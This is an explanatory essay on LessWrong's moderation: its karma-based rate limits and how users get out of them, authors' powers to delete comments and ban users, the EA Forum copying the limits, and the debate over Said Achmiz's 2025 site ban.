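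Arnold conceded that the safeguard didn't work well. People who write more collect more downvoters, even when readers like their comments overall, so a single strong downvote can trigger a limit. He also thought the system probably shouldn't have limited bhauth. When another user complained of having to wait seven days to post, however, Arnold replied that a single downvote couldn't trigger a limit. In fact, it can if an active user has already reached the minimum number of downvoters. It can also limit a newcomer with no karma, because the limit for negative total karma doesn't require a minimum number of downvoters.

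Arnold suggested asking downvoters whether they thought the person should comment less in general, and counting only the downvotes of those who said yes. Bhauth disliked this because he expected voters to find the question annoying, not to answer it objectively, and rarely to look through the person's history first. Bhauth preferred basing recent karma on the last 400 votes instead of the last 20 contributions, giving older votes less weight, and making a normal vote worth half a strong one. In the example above, one opponent would find it much harder to change a recent karma based on hundreds of votes.

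### Getting out again

The limits also give users a reason to write comments that nobody will vote on. Nesov noticed that people could escape a limit by posting as many neutral comments as it allowed, until the downvoted ones were no longer among their last 20 comments. Arnold had noticed this too and decided to wait to see if it became a problem. He warned that moderators could give a harsher limit to anyone who tried it.

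This method is slow if the downvoted comments are recent. In the example, neutral comments would first push out the user's older contributions, including the upvoted ones, so recent karma could fall further. If the two downvoted comments were the newest, the user would have to post 20 more to remove both, which would take almost three weeks at one a day. A good comment could work much faster. If it received two points from other readers and no upvoted comment dropped out at the same time, recent karma would rise from −6 to −4 and only the hourly limit would remain.

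Waiting doesn't raise a user's recent karma. One user who had hit the hourly limit complained that it made no sense to tell him to slow down, because his last 20 comments went back months. Another user told several people about his limit in private messages, and some of them upvoted his posts going back years. Arnold thought this might count as voter fraud. He said users could upvote a few recent comments that seemed to have been treated unfairly, but could not go through someone's whole history upvoting it.

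There is little evidence of how often any of this happens. Achmiz thought bhauth's advice pointed to "extremely bad incentives", while Habryka believed the automatic limits affected very few people, though he wanted to check. Achmiz replied by citing Milton Friedman's thermostat. Friedman, an economist, had observed that a good thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature however hard the heating is running, so a naive observer might conclude that the heating does nothing. Achmiz presumably meant that few users hit the limits because many had already changed what they wrote. Habryka had accepted that a rule affecting few people could still discourage others. After hearing about the seven-day wait, he said such a harsh limit for a single exchange seemed "quite bad" and that he would talk to his colleagues about changing the numbers.

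Voters may also change their behavior. One commenter, who had never noticed a problem with prolific but mediocre writers, said he was now more reluctant to strongly downvote anything short of spam, trolling or the worst nonsense. If many voters feel the same way, votes will give the software less information than Arnold expected.

### Poor comments and comments that are hard to judge

Arnold described the tradeoff in his reply to bhauth. A rate limit strict enough to stop people who clog up a discussion with mediocre comments will sometimes catch people whose comments are controversial or hard to evaluate, because karma doesn't reliably distinguish the two groups. The second group's comments may be correct, or may be worth encouraging even when they are wrong.

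The problem is hardest with technical claims. Bhauth believed that readers had downvoted a simple factual statement because they didn't know it was true. Arnold agreed that this could happen, but said that cranks also make technical-sounding claims and that having many cranks around drives away people doing serious work. He couldn't think of a simple change to the software or the culture that would solve this. He thought some wrongly limited users were acceptable, though he considered it reasonable to think otherwise, and he said that even one case was a reason to look for a more accurate measure.

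Before the automatic limits existed, one user raised a different objection, that outright bans were safer than rate limits because a ban is at least visible. The user reasoned that people can judge ideas on their merits when every member can speak freely, but that letting some members speak more than others skews the argument without anyone noticing. Arnold had considered putting a small icon beside the names of limited users so that others would know why they weren't replying. Without such a marker, readers may take a limited user's silence for a concession.

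### The EA Forum copies the limits

In August 2025, Sarah Cheng announced that the EA Forum was replacing its few automatic limits with LessWrong's. More new users were posting large amounts of low-quality AI-generated text, and she hoped the limits would keep it from crowding out better writing. The forum also labels posts that a detector flags as AI-written, but rate limits don't require anyone to determine whether AI wrote a text. Cheng thought the thresholds might need adjusting for the EA Forum and planned to monitor how often users reached them.

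A user named Jason worried that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence people with unpopular views. He proposed limiting users only if they had low karma and about two-thirds of the votes on their recent writing were negative. In the example of the user with 3,000 karma, this would stop one opponent from outweighing a larger number of satisfied readers. He also wanted the limit to require a poor reaction to several contributions, since an otherwise decent user might occasionally write something terrible.

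Jason wanted a moderator to review an established user's record before any rate limit took effect. Someone with a reasonable record was unlikely to start posting piles of AI-generated text, so if the software flagged such a person, it was more likely that voters were punishing an unpopular opinion. Newer users would get the limit at once but could appeal to a moderator, who should not assume that the software was right.

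Cheng said her team would consider this when it had more data. Jason's review would probably take little time if established users rarely hit the limits, as he expected. Appeals from newcomers would take more time, because moderators would again be reading the work of people the software was supposed to handle for them. LessWrong users still treat Arnold's post as the reference on the subject, and someone linked to it on August 22, 2026, in a discussion on the shortform page of Wei Dai, a longtime contributor.

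## Authors' control over comments on their own posts

An author's moderation powers on LessWrong cover only that author's posts, while rate limits apply to a user across the whole site. Habryka announced these powers on February 18, 2018, in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, a week before Arnold published his plan for a Public Archipelago.

### What an author can do

Habryka let users with 100 karma moderate the comments on their personal blog posts, and users with 2,000 karma moderate the comments on all their posts, including those on the front page. The higher threshold was a compromise, because the team saw the front page as a public forum that should reflect the whole community's views, but promotion could feel like a punishment if authors lost control of a post's comments when moderators moved it there.

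Habryka expected to raise the 2,000 figure after LessWrong imported votes from the old site. Arnold still listed it as 2,000 in 2019. When Habryka corrected another detail of the announcement in 2025, he did not change either number. Both probably still apply, though he may not have checked them.

An author who qualifies has four options:

- delete a comment, with or without a public notice giving the reason
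- delete a comment and all the replies to it without leaving a trace
- ban a user from commenting on one post
- ban a user from commenting on any of the author's posts.

The software sends the text of a deleted comment back to the person who wrote it, who can then publish it somewhere else.

An author has to choose one of three moderation styles before using any of these powers. "Easy Going" authors delete only obvious spam and trolling. "Norm Enforcing" authors try to apply particular rules, which they can write out for commenters. "Reign of Terror" authors delete anything they find annoying or counterproductive. The style appears below the comment box when someone starts typing, so people who only read the post may never see it. One user looked for it on authors' profiles in 2025 and couldn't find it.

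Under the "Reign of Terror" setting, commenters know that their comments may be deleted but have very little guidance on how to avoid it. Achmiz complained about this in 2025 after seeing a post with that setting. He said he had no idea what the post's author would judge to be counterproductive, and doubted that anyone else did. He thought people would stop putting time into comments that could be deleted on a whim.

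### Deletion without a trace

Achmiz had also made one of the first objections in 2018. He worried most about authors removing comments or banning people without any public sign. He wanted at least a public log of every such action, and preferably a notice in the discussion itself. He pointed out that Scott Alexander ran his own blog as an open reign of terror but still marked warnings and bans in red where they happened. Achmiz thought this had contributed to the blog's reputation for open-mindedness.

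Another commenter thought it was futile to argue about the merits because Yudkowsky would not publish on the new site unless he could delete comments without a trace. The commenter said the thresholds gave Yudkowsky that power while excluding most other frontpage authors. They thought the team was probably right to accept the deal but should not present it as a matter of principle.

Habryka agreed that Yudkowsky's condition had been "a big consideration", but said that even before the two discussed it, he had wanted authors to moderate their own posts. Yudkowsky had asked for traceless deletion, not control over frontpage posts. Habryka also wanted traceless deletion, for dealing with spam. One repeat offender had left over 100 comments on a single post, and Habryka didn't want readers to scroll past 100 deletion markers.

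Habryka liked the idea of a log, and LessWrong later built one. It only partly solves the problem, because few readers of an essay will check a separate page to see whom its author has banned. Achmiz suggested a flag on each affected post that would direct readers to the relevant entries. Habryka compared the log to accounting records, which people consult when they suspect something is wrong. By 2025 he said he wouldn't mind showing the number of bans and deletions below an author's comment section. That would help readers judge whether a post had gone unchallenged or its author had shielded it from criticism, though they still wouldn't know what the missing comments would have contained.

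### Wei Dai's objection

The argument resumed in the summer of 2025, after Gordon Worley, a LessWrong author, banned Achmiz from his posts. Achmiz had criticized a pro-religion post by Worley. His comment had a karma score of 39 and an agreement score of 34. It was the top comment on the post and ranked sixth among the popular comments on the site. The discussion moved to Habryka's old announcement, which has 335 comments according to LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page. Habryka estimated the thread at about 61,000 words.

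Wei Dai objected to letting authors moderate comments on their own posts. He argued that they would have to judge their critics when they are most likely to be biased, and would be tempted to silence the harshest or most effective ones. He didn't trust himself with this power and had more or less committed to deleting only obvious spam. He had sometimes dismissed a criticism of his own work as a poor comment, then reread it after other people upvoted it and changed his mind, which couldn't have happened if he had already deleted it.

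Wei Dai thought a ban also did harm beyond the person it excluded. It discouraged other critics, made the remaining criticism harder to find and hid the fact that the author was ignoring someone. He asked what an author would gain from a ban that did none of this. One benefit is that the author no longer has to read comments from someone they find unpleasant. He accepted that some authors wanted this, but thought they could have it without a ban.

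When Achmiz read a convincing new idea, he first wanted to know what other people thought of it, because they might know more than he did or have noticed a problem he had missed. He also learned from how the author answered serious objections. He therefore thought critics should get attention in proportion to the work they criticized, as in encyclopedia articles that describe a theory alongside the main arguments against it.

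### Why the moderators defended the tool

Habryka thought this gave critics too much. He argued that an author attracts readers by doing good work, and that if the author can't ban people, anyone can use that audience to promote a bad argument. He said he would not use LessWrong as an ordinary author if he couldn't ban people. If a banned critic had something important to say, someone else could post a link to it under the original essay, and if nobody was willing to, he didn't think much had been lost.

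Habryka also believed, with about 85% confidence, that bad commenters had driven away far more good critics than bans by authors had. He based this on hundreds of interviews with users and conversations with hundreds of people who had chosen to publish elsewhere. Achmiz replied that Habryka couldn't possibly know, since some people give up before they post anything. The interviews are better evidence than either man's intuition, but only Habryka has reported their results. People who left because of unpleasant comments may also have been easier for him to find than people who never wrote a criticism because they expected an author to remove it.

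Authors sometimes ban people because of personal history rather than criticism. Ben Pace, another moderator, believed that one occasional commenter had stolen money from another, and he could see why the victim wouldn't want replies from that person. Other conflicts came from failed relationships or business dealings. Site staff usually can't see this history, and an author may not want to describe it to a moderator they have never met. This is a good argument for giving authors some protection, and Wei Dai was willing to accommodate such cases.

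Pace worried more than Habryka about the harm to critics. He thought authors could abuse their power, and that LessWrong needed people to keep talking despite conflict and unpleasantness. If one author banned many good contributors, he would probably want to take the power away. Habryka said he checked the list of author bans about once a week. Achmiz tested the system by banning a new user he knew nothing about, and the software didn't ask for a reason. Habryka said he would ignore a random ban like that but would notice if an author banned an active commenter who supplied criticism the author's posts otherwise lacked. Even then, he probably wouldn't act on a single ban.

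Wei Dai asked what would happen if an author banned their most effective critics. Pace said it would depend. If three banned critics published their objections together and earned more karma than the original post, he would be satisfied. If an author's only critic left the site after a ban, he might remove the author's moderation power and invite the critic back. Wei Dai wanted guidelines, set in advance, on what authors could and couldn't do, and thought it odd that there were none if the team really expected many people to use the tool.

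Habryka's most practical argument was that author bans let him ban fewer people from the whole site. Someone who annoys one author may be useful to another, and an author ban lets both have what they want. Habryka would ban Achmiz from the whole site if the only alternative were not banning him at all. The site ban he imposed that August weakens this argument.

### Criticizing an author for banning someone

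Pace stressed that the moderators didn't necessarily share an author's standards. They wanted authors to be able to set different standards without other users punishing them each time. Some of Pace's favorite comments on LessWrong lowered somebody's status, and he would not have wanted a general rule against such comments.

Wei Dai asked whether criticizing a ban would itself count as punishment. Pace said users could object to a particular ban if they made clear that they weren't attacking all bans. He worried about responses that made authors feel they could never use the tool without damaging their reputations. He compared a banned user who complained loudly to someone who makes a scene whenever another person prefers to keep their distance, perhaps because of body odor.

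The comparison works for two people who don't get along, but a ban that keeps a correction off a widely read post also affects other readers. Pace's standard is also hard to follow. Wei Dai thought it was a mistake to give authors the power to ban at all, and an author who had just banned someone could easily take that argument as a claim that the ban was illegitimate.

Zack M. Davis, who later wrote the 2026 critique of the Achmiz ban, asked for an explicit rule, such as one allowing complaints about bans only in designated threads. He disliked author bans because they blocked criticism, but could tolerate them because everyone had the same right to use them. Pace didn't want to rely entirely on rules of behavior and thought moderators sometimes had to look at the outcome, including whether authors still felt able to use their tools. Pace's approach gives moderators more room to deal with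 a campaign of harassment, but a critic can't know beforehand whether an author will feel intimidated.

### Muting instead of banning

Wei Dai's alternative was a mute list. If an author muted someone, that person could still comment, but the software would hide the comments from the author and flag them for everyone else. It would do the same with any replies to those comments. The author could avoid the exchange, and readers would still see the criticism and know why the author hadn't answered. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, already had a simpler version that let users ignore someone, and Achmiz thought it was better than banning in almost every way.

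The moderators found this awkward. Pace said that one person ignoring another in a group conversation affects everyone else. A third person may bring the muted person's point back into the author's discussion. Others may take the author's silence to mean that the author has no answer. He preferred two separate conversations. He was more comfortable with bans if the site displayed critical posts prominently above the comments.

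Habryka objected to the design because flags on individual comments would add clutter and commenters wouldn't know what the author could see. He also thought authors would be reluctant to use a feature that publicly marked each person they had muted, especially when they couldn't see how other people reacted. He had considered letting authors move comments to a second comment section at the bottom of the page, but none of his designs satisfied him. Wei Dai disliked this idea because few readers would scroll down that far, and a biased author could still bury a good objection.

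Habryka raised several objections to muting, and Wei Dai suspected that the team wanted authors to have a lot of control without making it too visible. Habryka denied this, pointing to the public log, and said that angry crowds on the internet are quick to call any moderation censorship. Both may be right. A visible mark helps readers judge how an author treats critics, and some authors will avoid the feature for that reason.

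Wei Dai also asked why authors couldn't get a moderator's approval first, if bans were so rare. Habryka had said he would have refused almost none of the bans on the list. Prior approval would therefore create little work and block few bans, but it would reassure critics that someone other than the author they had criticized had looked at the case. However, authors with private reasons for a ban would have to explain them to a stranger.

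### Can a critical post replace a comment?

A banned user can still publish a separate post, and the moderators relied heavily on this. Beneath each post, LessWrong automatically lists other posts that link to it, a feature called pingbacks. Habryka wanted readers to be able to find a refutation right below any mistaken post and thought pingbacks achieved this. He also trusted karma more for posts than for comments. Most posts have fewer than ten comments, readers rarely downvote those comments, and after a round or two of replies the people arguing cast most of the votes. Karma matters much more in a list of hundreds of posts, where it largely determines which ones people read.

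He thought votes could mislead even in the case of the Achmiz comment, and guessed that most of the people who upvoted it had not read Worley's post. Pace had voted to agree with the comment after reading only the first few paragraphs of the post, though he later read the rest and stood by his vote.

One moderator said much of the most substantial criticism on LessWrong had appeared as posts or quick takes, including Yudkowsky's critique of a well-known report on AI timelines. Pace thought posts also gave people time to get over their first emotional reaction and write a better answer.

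Achmiz disagreed with almost all of this. He argued that people can discuss a dozen points at once in a comment section and correct a misunderstanding within minutes, whereas people replying through posts have to wait for each other, deal with every point together and hope that readers find the whole series. He added that many people who would write two useful sentences under an essay will never write an essay of their own. He also rejected the idea that someone else would make the same criticism, saying that he had often left a bad post for others to answer and nobody had.

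The two sides had different kinds of criticism in mind. A long post is a good place to attack a research program, and may reach more people than a comment would, but it is a poor place to point out that a paragraph is unclear, that a claim has an obvious exception or that the author has forgotten a standard counterargument. Wei Dai was worried about these smaller corrections. A moderator answered that many people could notice a basic mistake, so banning a few users would rarely leave it uncorrected, and that a person with rare expertise could earn plenty of karma by writing a post. This is plausible for a popular essay, but a technical post with four comments may have only one reader able and willing to point out the error.

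Habryka conceded that if an author says something wrong in a comment, a post criticizing it gets no link beside that comment. He had considered adding pingbacks to comments and thought the case for them would become stronger if bans became more common.

### How often authors use the tool

Nobody in the 2025 debate gave an exact count of how many commenters authors had banned from their posts. One moderator guessed that there had been 30 to 100 bans, each by one author against one commenter, over about seven years, or roughly 4 to 14 a year, on a site with around 4,000 logged-in users a week. The moderator thought the number could grow tenfold and nearly all good commenters would still not find it noticeably harder to criticize. The estimate doesn't include deleted comments.

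Habryka and Wei Dai explained the low number differently. Habryka attributed it to the "constant social attacks" that authors faced when they tried to moderate, and wished they would delete comments and ban users much more often. Wei Dai suggested that authors might seldom need to ban anyone because the threat of a ban had already driven critics away. Some authors also didn't know they could ban users. In 2026 Davis pointed to a user who had just found out, and argued that the team should have publicized author bans before it banned Achmiz from the whole site.

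A count of bans also doesn't show how much each banned user would have commented. A handful of bans can keep hundreds of comments off the posts that most people read if several prominent authors ban the same prolific critic, while readers lose nothing when an author bans someone who would never have commented again. Measuring the effect would require comparing how often banned users commented on those authors' posts before and after the bans, and checking whether anyone else made the same points.

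The EA Forum's version of the tool has been much less controversial. The warnings and bans on the forum's public list of moderator comments come from staff, so the list doesn't show how often authors moderate their own posts. Authors also have less need for special powers because the forum has a general rule of kindness. Achmiz didn't see this as an advantage. He thought LessWrong already had a "dire lack of good criticism" and was becoming more like the EA Forum, which he considered worse.

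## The dispute over terse, demanding criticism

LessWrong's moderators argued with Said Achmiz about his comments for roughly eight years before they banned him. He often wrote a single sentence asking an author for an example or a definition, and he kept asking if the answer didn't satisfy him. People disagreed about whether a critic may keep doing this, on post after post, while leaving most of the work of answering to others, though hardly anyone thought it was wrong to ask for an example.

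Davis quotes a typical exchange in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, his long reply to the ban. An author mentioned having "heard of some really awful real-world cases" of a problem. Achmiz answered, "Could you cite some such cases?" and added that looking at them would be instructive. A newcomer would see a polite question, but someone who knew Achmiz might suspect that he thought the author had no cases. Davis concedes that this suspicion would be fair.

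In 2018, Achmiz left an even shorter comment on an essay by Benjamin Hoffman, who posts as Benquo, about how to explain things so that people can use what they learn. Hoffman complained in one passage that schools taught skills with no connection to students' ordinary lives, and in another that these skills were unlike the ones in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz put the two passages together and wrote, "Hm." He later explained that he thought fantasy stories were a poor model for teaching practical skills.

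### From the first warning to the ban

Achmiz had commented on LessWrong since 2010. He had built a website for the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays, and helped build GreaterWrong. Pace wrote in 2023 that nobody outside MIRI and Lightcone had done more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive. Habryka says this work made the team much slower to ban him.

The first warning came around 2017, after Achmiz answered a question about Double Crux, a technique for finding the source of a disagreement. He called its origin at the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization close to LessWrong, "an anti-endorsement". A moderator told him to change his behavior or face a ban. He replied that taking so much care over tone would be more trouble than posting was worth to him. He kept posting in the same way, and the team didn't ban him.

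In 2018, Pace gave Achmiz an official warning after a thread of about 32,000 words. Achmiz would get a second warning and a month's suspension if he had another long exchange in which he made a writer do a lot of "interpretive labour" (figuring out what someone means) and did little of it himself. Habryka then wrote about 40 comments to him in another thread, over a New Year's holiday. According to Arnold, Achmiz said he couldn't change his general style but would obey specific rules. The team had trouble writing such a rule. Arnold explained that if moderators only punish comments that score at least 3 out of 10 for badness, they will never punish someone whose comments score 2.9, however many that person writes.

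The next crisis involved Duncan Sabien, a popular author of essays on rationality. Sabien wanted moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day, and he had proposed his own discourse guidelines. In 2023 he published an essay called *Killing Socrates*, which Arnold considered a thinly veiled attempt to turn the community against Achmiz. Achmiz could not reply under it because Sabien had banned him from his posts. Arnold thought authors should have to let everyone comment on posts that try to change the site's norms. But he thought events had partly vindicated Sabien, since anyone who complains about a pattern of small offenses will seem to be overreacting to the latest one.

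Arnold banned both men until they reached an agreement with the team. He believed each followed the rules but was working hard to turn LessWrong into a different site from the one its moderators wanted. Achmiz was eventually limited to three comments per post per week for three months. The discussion under Arnold's post had reached 560 comments and about 64,000 words.

Habryka had also suggested to Arnold that Achmiz be offered between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less in certain contexts. He said the latest dispute alone had taken about two and a half weeks of staff time, from engineers who could earn around $270,000 a year elsewhere. At that salary, the time was worth about $13,000. One astonished user objected that people would learn to be just annoying enough for a payout. Habryka wasn't very worried, because he thought only about 100 users had contributed as much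 as Achmiz, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost less than Lightcone's annual budget.

Habryka thought Achmiz behaved better for a few months after the rate limit. The quarrel over Worley's author ban came in the summer of 2025, and in August Habryka banned Achmiz from the whole site for three years. The trigger for the final decision was therefore how Achmiz had talked about authors who banned people. Habryka said Achmiz had called for those authors to "face censure". Achmiz replied that he had only argued for his views and had never asked anyone to do anything.

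### Sneering and flattery

Habryka justified the ban partly by describing two ways an online community can go wrong. He called them attractors because he thought communities tend to slide into them.

In the "sneer attractor", people mock outsiders without saying what exactly is wrong with them. Each reader fills in a different complaint, so the group seems to agree even though its members may share only their dislike. They aren't trying to build anything together, and they learn little from the criticism. Habryka feared that such a forum would stop producing new ideas.

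In the "LinkedIn attractor", named after the professional networking site, members praise each other because each benefits from a good reputation, and they treat public criticism as disloyal. This harms outsiders who need to know whom to trust but are too scattered to have any say in the arrangement.

Habryka credited Achmiz with protecting LessWrong from the second danger but thought he pushed it toward the first. He said that more than half the people he asked about the site's culture either praised it for making writers defend their arguments or complained that commenters tore apart minor points with contempt. When he looked into where these impressions came from, he often found a comment by Achmiz. These conversations are evidence, although only Habryka has described them, but his prediction that sneering could kill LessWrong is a guess.

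Achmiz is an odd example of the sneer attractor as Habryka defined it. Sneerers never say what their objection is, but Davis points out that Achmiz would explain his at length when asked. Habryka later claimed that in the thread on Hoffman's essay, Achmiz "refuses to do much cognitive labor" after his opening remark. Yet Achmiz wrote a 750-word comment there that Habryka called great at the time and thought might deserve its own post. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments of his in the thread, totaling almost 6,000 words.

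The comparison does fit the opening "Hm." An author can't tell from that comment what the objection is, so they have to ask or guess. Achmiz was willing to explain, but only after someone else had done the extra work.

### Five minutes for every one

Habryka estimated that an author needs about five times as long to answer a critical comment well as the critic needs to write it. He called this his best guess and gave no measurements. The critic can also stop replying at any time, while the author usually feels obliged to continue.

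If a question takes two minutes to write and ten to answer, a critic who puts one question to each of 30 authors spends an hour and creates five hours of work. Habryka compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone disables a website by flooding it with requests. The method works equally well against good and bad essays. He added that the ratio does no harm where people trust each other and becomes a problem only when a critic is hostile.

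Davis considers the ratio irrelevant. Questions are usually easier to ask than to answer, and an honest author should be glad to learn about a flaw. If a question is stupid, readers can downvote it. Good answers also tend to earn more karma than the questions that prompted them, so he thinks authors get a fair reward for the extra work.

But an author has to spend time finding out which questions reveal a flaw, and karma doesn't make up for that time. Hoffman said that he could in principle ignore Achmiz's unhelpful questions, but that it took effort to identify them and he was unsure when to stop answering. He also thought Achmiz's first comment had drawn his attention away from a better one by somebody else.

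Habryka's argument also has a gap, because five hours of answers may be worthwhile if hundreds of readers needed them. The ratio therefore matters much less than the share of questions that deserved an answer. Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone in a mathematics seminar who keeps asking questions that the speaker can easily answer. Achmiz invited readers to test the comparison by finding all his requests for examples and counting how often anyone readily supplied some. He argued that if few people did, his questions were not easy to answer.

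The count would be interesting but hard to interpret. Authors may have failed to answer because they had no examples, because they were busy, or because they had learned to avoid Achmiz.

Even Sabien said that asking for examples was basic and useful, but he objected when such requests made up 85% or more of what someone contributed. Gwern, a well-known pseudonymous writer, thought LessWrong needed more requests for examples and that authors who had none should admit it. Arnold found most of Achmiz's comments reasonable and good. He usually valued the first one or two in a thread and thought the damage came from the long arguments that followed.

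If Arnold was right, the limit of three comments per post fit the problem well, because it allowed the useful questions and cut off the argument. He had also considered a limit that would apply only after readers had downvoted several comments, but it would have taken more programming. But a limit can stretch a quarrel out over weeks, and another user imagined that hearing from Achmiz exactly once a day would be even more annoying.

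### Who votes at the bottom of a thread

Habryka distrusted votes in comment threads generally, and especially in these arguments. He believed that after three or four replies, nearly all the votes came from moderators and a few very active users who took a strong interest in Achmiz. If the moderators didn't vote, the scores on Achmiz's replies rose and those on the author's fell. An author could easily mistake these scores for the opinion of the whole site.

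This is plausible on a site where one strong vote can be worth nine points or more. But Habryka said he doesn't look at vote data and wasn't confident in the explanation. He counted the loss of voting rights as a reason for a site ban, but this ban removed only Achmiz's votes, and the other active users could still vote.

### Does an author have to answer?

In a 2020 comment that Habryka quoted in the announcement, Achmiz wrote, "There is always an obligation by any author to respond to anyone's comment", provided the comment was a simple request for a definition or an example. He added that if the author didn't respond, readers should conclude that the author was ignorant, and that people who had no time for commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum. Habryka thought this showed why authors couldn't just ignore Achmiz. Moderators had told Achmiz that no such obligation existed, but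 most authors had never seen that discussion and felt the pressure anyway.

Achmiz had qualified his statement on the day he made it, saying that someone else could reply instead of the author, or the author could address the question in later work. In 2023 he wrote that people should feel free to downvote and ignore any comment they considered unproductive, including his own. Davis accuses Habryka of misrepresenting Achmiz by quoting the first statement at length. Habryka linked to the clarification in a footnote, but few readers are likely to have followed the link.

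The later statements soften Achmiz's position less than Davis suggests. Achmiz still thought that simple requests for examples were productive almost by definition. An author could ignore a bad comment, but Achmiz thought such requests were rarely bad.

Davis also defends inferring ignorance from silence. An author who has no examples is more likely to stay silent than one who has plenty, so silence is some evidence of ignorance, and a forum can't forbid people to notice evidence. The probabilistic reasoning is correct, but the evidence may be weak. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that the author has an example. Authors without one stay silent 90% of the time, and authors with one stay silent 60% of the time because they are busy or tired of arguing. After seeing no reply, the reader should raise the probability of ignorance only from 50% to 60%, which is far too little to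 justify treating the author as ignorant.

How much an unanswered question should change readers' views depends on how often informed authors ignore questions. If many authors avoid a particular critic because they dislike dealing with him, readers can infer even less from their silence about what they know. Achmiz's reputation therefore weakened the test he wanted readers to apply.

### Judgments that nobody states

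Habryka felt most strongly about what Achmiz left unsaid. He described a cycle that begins with a question implying the author has done something wrong. The author replies at length, but Achmiz finds the reply inadequate. When the author asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz says he is only discussing the subject and not judging anyone. The author starts to doubt their sanity, gives up and perhaps never posts again. Habryka presented this as a general tendency and acknowledged that many conversations went differently.

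Habryka used an argument from the economics of crime to explain why the penalty should be severe. If an offender gains *G* from an offense and has a probability *p* of being caught, a penalty *F* deters the offense only if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. If moderators catch one veiled insult in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. He thought moderators rarely caught this kind of aggression because it was easy to deny.

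The formula doesn't account for moderators' mistakes. Veiled insults are hard to catch because they look like innocent questions, so moderators who punish them will sometimes punish a commenter who meant no insult. A harsher penalty makes each mistake more serious. The formula therefore supports harsh treatment only when moderators can be fairly sure they have read the comment correctly.

Davis thinks Achmiz was being polite. If Achmiz suspected an author of bluffing, a question was kinder than an accusation, and fairer, since the author might have had good examples. Davis also doubts that moderators would have preferred open hostility. Habryka had said he could handle disdain if people expressed it openly. But when Davis accused the team of giving in to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned in other threads. Davis concludes that LessWrong now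 expects critics to protect the reputations of insiders, though he says he is less confident about this than about the rest of his case.

His argument assumes that a critic must either hide contempt or express it, but a critic can also state an objection to the author's argument. Achmiz could have written under Hoffman's essay that survival in an adventure story is a bad model for practical education. This would have been no ruder than "Hm." and would have given Hoffman something to answer. Stating an objection works less well when the critic doesn't know whether the author has any evidence. In the exchange about awful cases, a plain question was probably the best comment.

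Habryka used the case to give other users guidance. He wrote that commenters are "at least somewhat responsible" for the subtext that others find in their writing. An occasional misreading is fine, but a commenter has a problem if a substantial fraction of readers keep misreading them in the same way, especially when the misreading helps the commenter in arguments. He said moderators need the authority to "police the vibe of your comments" even when they can't explain which words caused it. He also told users not to win arguments by outlasting their opponents, and said that people who ask many questions, few of which the moderators find valuable, probably do more harm than good.

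He recognized that the rule on subtext conflicts with a norm he values, that LessWrong users should judge a claim on its merits, whatever it might imply about anyone's status. He also admitted that a community will sometimes pretend to misunderstand a critic, and said moderators had to take this into account.

Readers also don't form their impressions independently. Vaniver, a member of Lightcone's board who weakly supported the ban, observed that people had come to read Achmiz less charitably because they saw his name before the comment. Once a commenter has a bad reputation, a large number of hostile readings may be partly a result of it. Moderators could check this by showing some of the comments, with the name removed, to readers unfamiliar with the dispute.

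### Did he drive authors away?

Habryka wrote that Achmiz had received by far the most complaints of any user and that many top authors gave him as a top reason for not posting or commenting. In September 2025, a user called Sting asked for their names in *Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?*. Sting didn't think any of Habryka's example comments deserved a ban, but agreed that the claim about top authors would justify one if it was true. Sabien was the only such author Sting knew of.

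Davis searched for others and contacted some of the people Habryka had mentioned in an earlier discussion. The public record, with later additions from the people themselves, is mixed:

| Author | What they said about Achmiz |
|---|---|
| Duncan Sabien | Kept an essay off LessWrong because of him |
| Elizabeth van Nostrand | Thought it would be good if he left |
| Trinley Goldenberg | Felt a strong sense of sneering and thanked the moderators for the ban |
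| DirectedEvolution | Named him as one of three people who made LessWrong worse, but opposed site bans for causing discomfort |
| Lukas Gloor | Found his questions off-putting in 2023; a year later, had liked several of his comments |
| Jacob Falkovich | Wrote in 2018 that his negative feeling had "flipped entirely to become positive" |
| Scott Alexander | Had no direct opinion and remembered no personal experience |

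Habryka had named Alexander and Falkovich as authors whom Achmiz discouraged. Habryka told Davis that he had discussed Achmiz with Alexander in about 2019. Alexander didn't remember this but said he basically trusted Habryka. Falkovich had said that he stopped taking Achmiz's criticism as a sign of hatred once he understood that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose.

These corrections weaken Habryka's list, but they don't show that he invented the problem. Arnold recalled in 2023 that seven users with at least 2,000 karma, none of them moderators, had complained about Achmiz. One said they had left because of him, and three or four said that people like him made them participate less. Outsiders can't check these private complaints, and some may come from people in the table, but they do suggest that Sabien was not alone.

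Authors may also leave without blaming anyone. In *sunwillrise's Shortform*, sunwillrise listed several respected writers who had become less active and speculated that Achmiz had helped, at least a little, to drive away something they used to contribute, even if each of his comments had been worthwhile. Busy writers also have many other reasons to post less.

Habryka said the complaints had not determined his decision, since he had seen enough of Achmiz's comments to judge their effects himself. Davis replied that a theory about a commenter endangering the site should predict complaints from the site's authors, so Habryka should become less confident in the theory if the complaints turn out to be weaker than he thought. Davis is right, although Sabien's withheld essay and Arnold's seven complaints still count in Habryka's favor.

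Hoffman fits neither side's story well. Habryka guessed that Hoffman had left because of his fights with Achmiz and Sabien. Hoffman denied that the argument with Achmiz was a major reason, and he had published more than 20 posts in the two years after it. He found Achmiz annoying, rude and oddly sensitive to insults, with no sense of which demands for rigor mattered. When Davis sent him a list of Achmiz's best comments, he saw almost nothing except complaints about procedure. But he called the ban "stupid". He thought people who made bad arguments without upsetting anyone did more damage and were far more numerous.

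### What a forum owes its critics

Vaniver found Achmiz's questions easy to answer. He had once considered his thick skin a rationalist virtue, but later saw it as just a fact about himself, like his IQ. Davis answered that people can train themselves to take criticism. He argued that a site devoted to rationality shouldn't silence people with this strength to make those who lack it comfortable, just as it wouldn't ban intelligent users to reassure others.

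Vaniver replied to Davis that the dispute was about whether Achmiz should demand more fortitude from other people than a typical commenter does, not about Achmiz's own fortitude. Vaniver accepted the value of truth but thought Achmiz and Davis gave no weight to hurt feelings. He cited the Royal Society, the scientific body founded in 17th-century London. Its members cared about manners, he said, because they wanted people to keep attending meetings and supplying observations.

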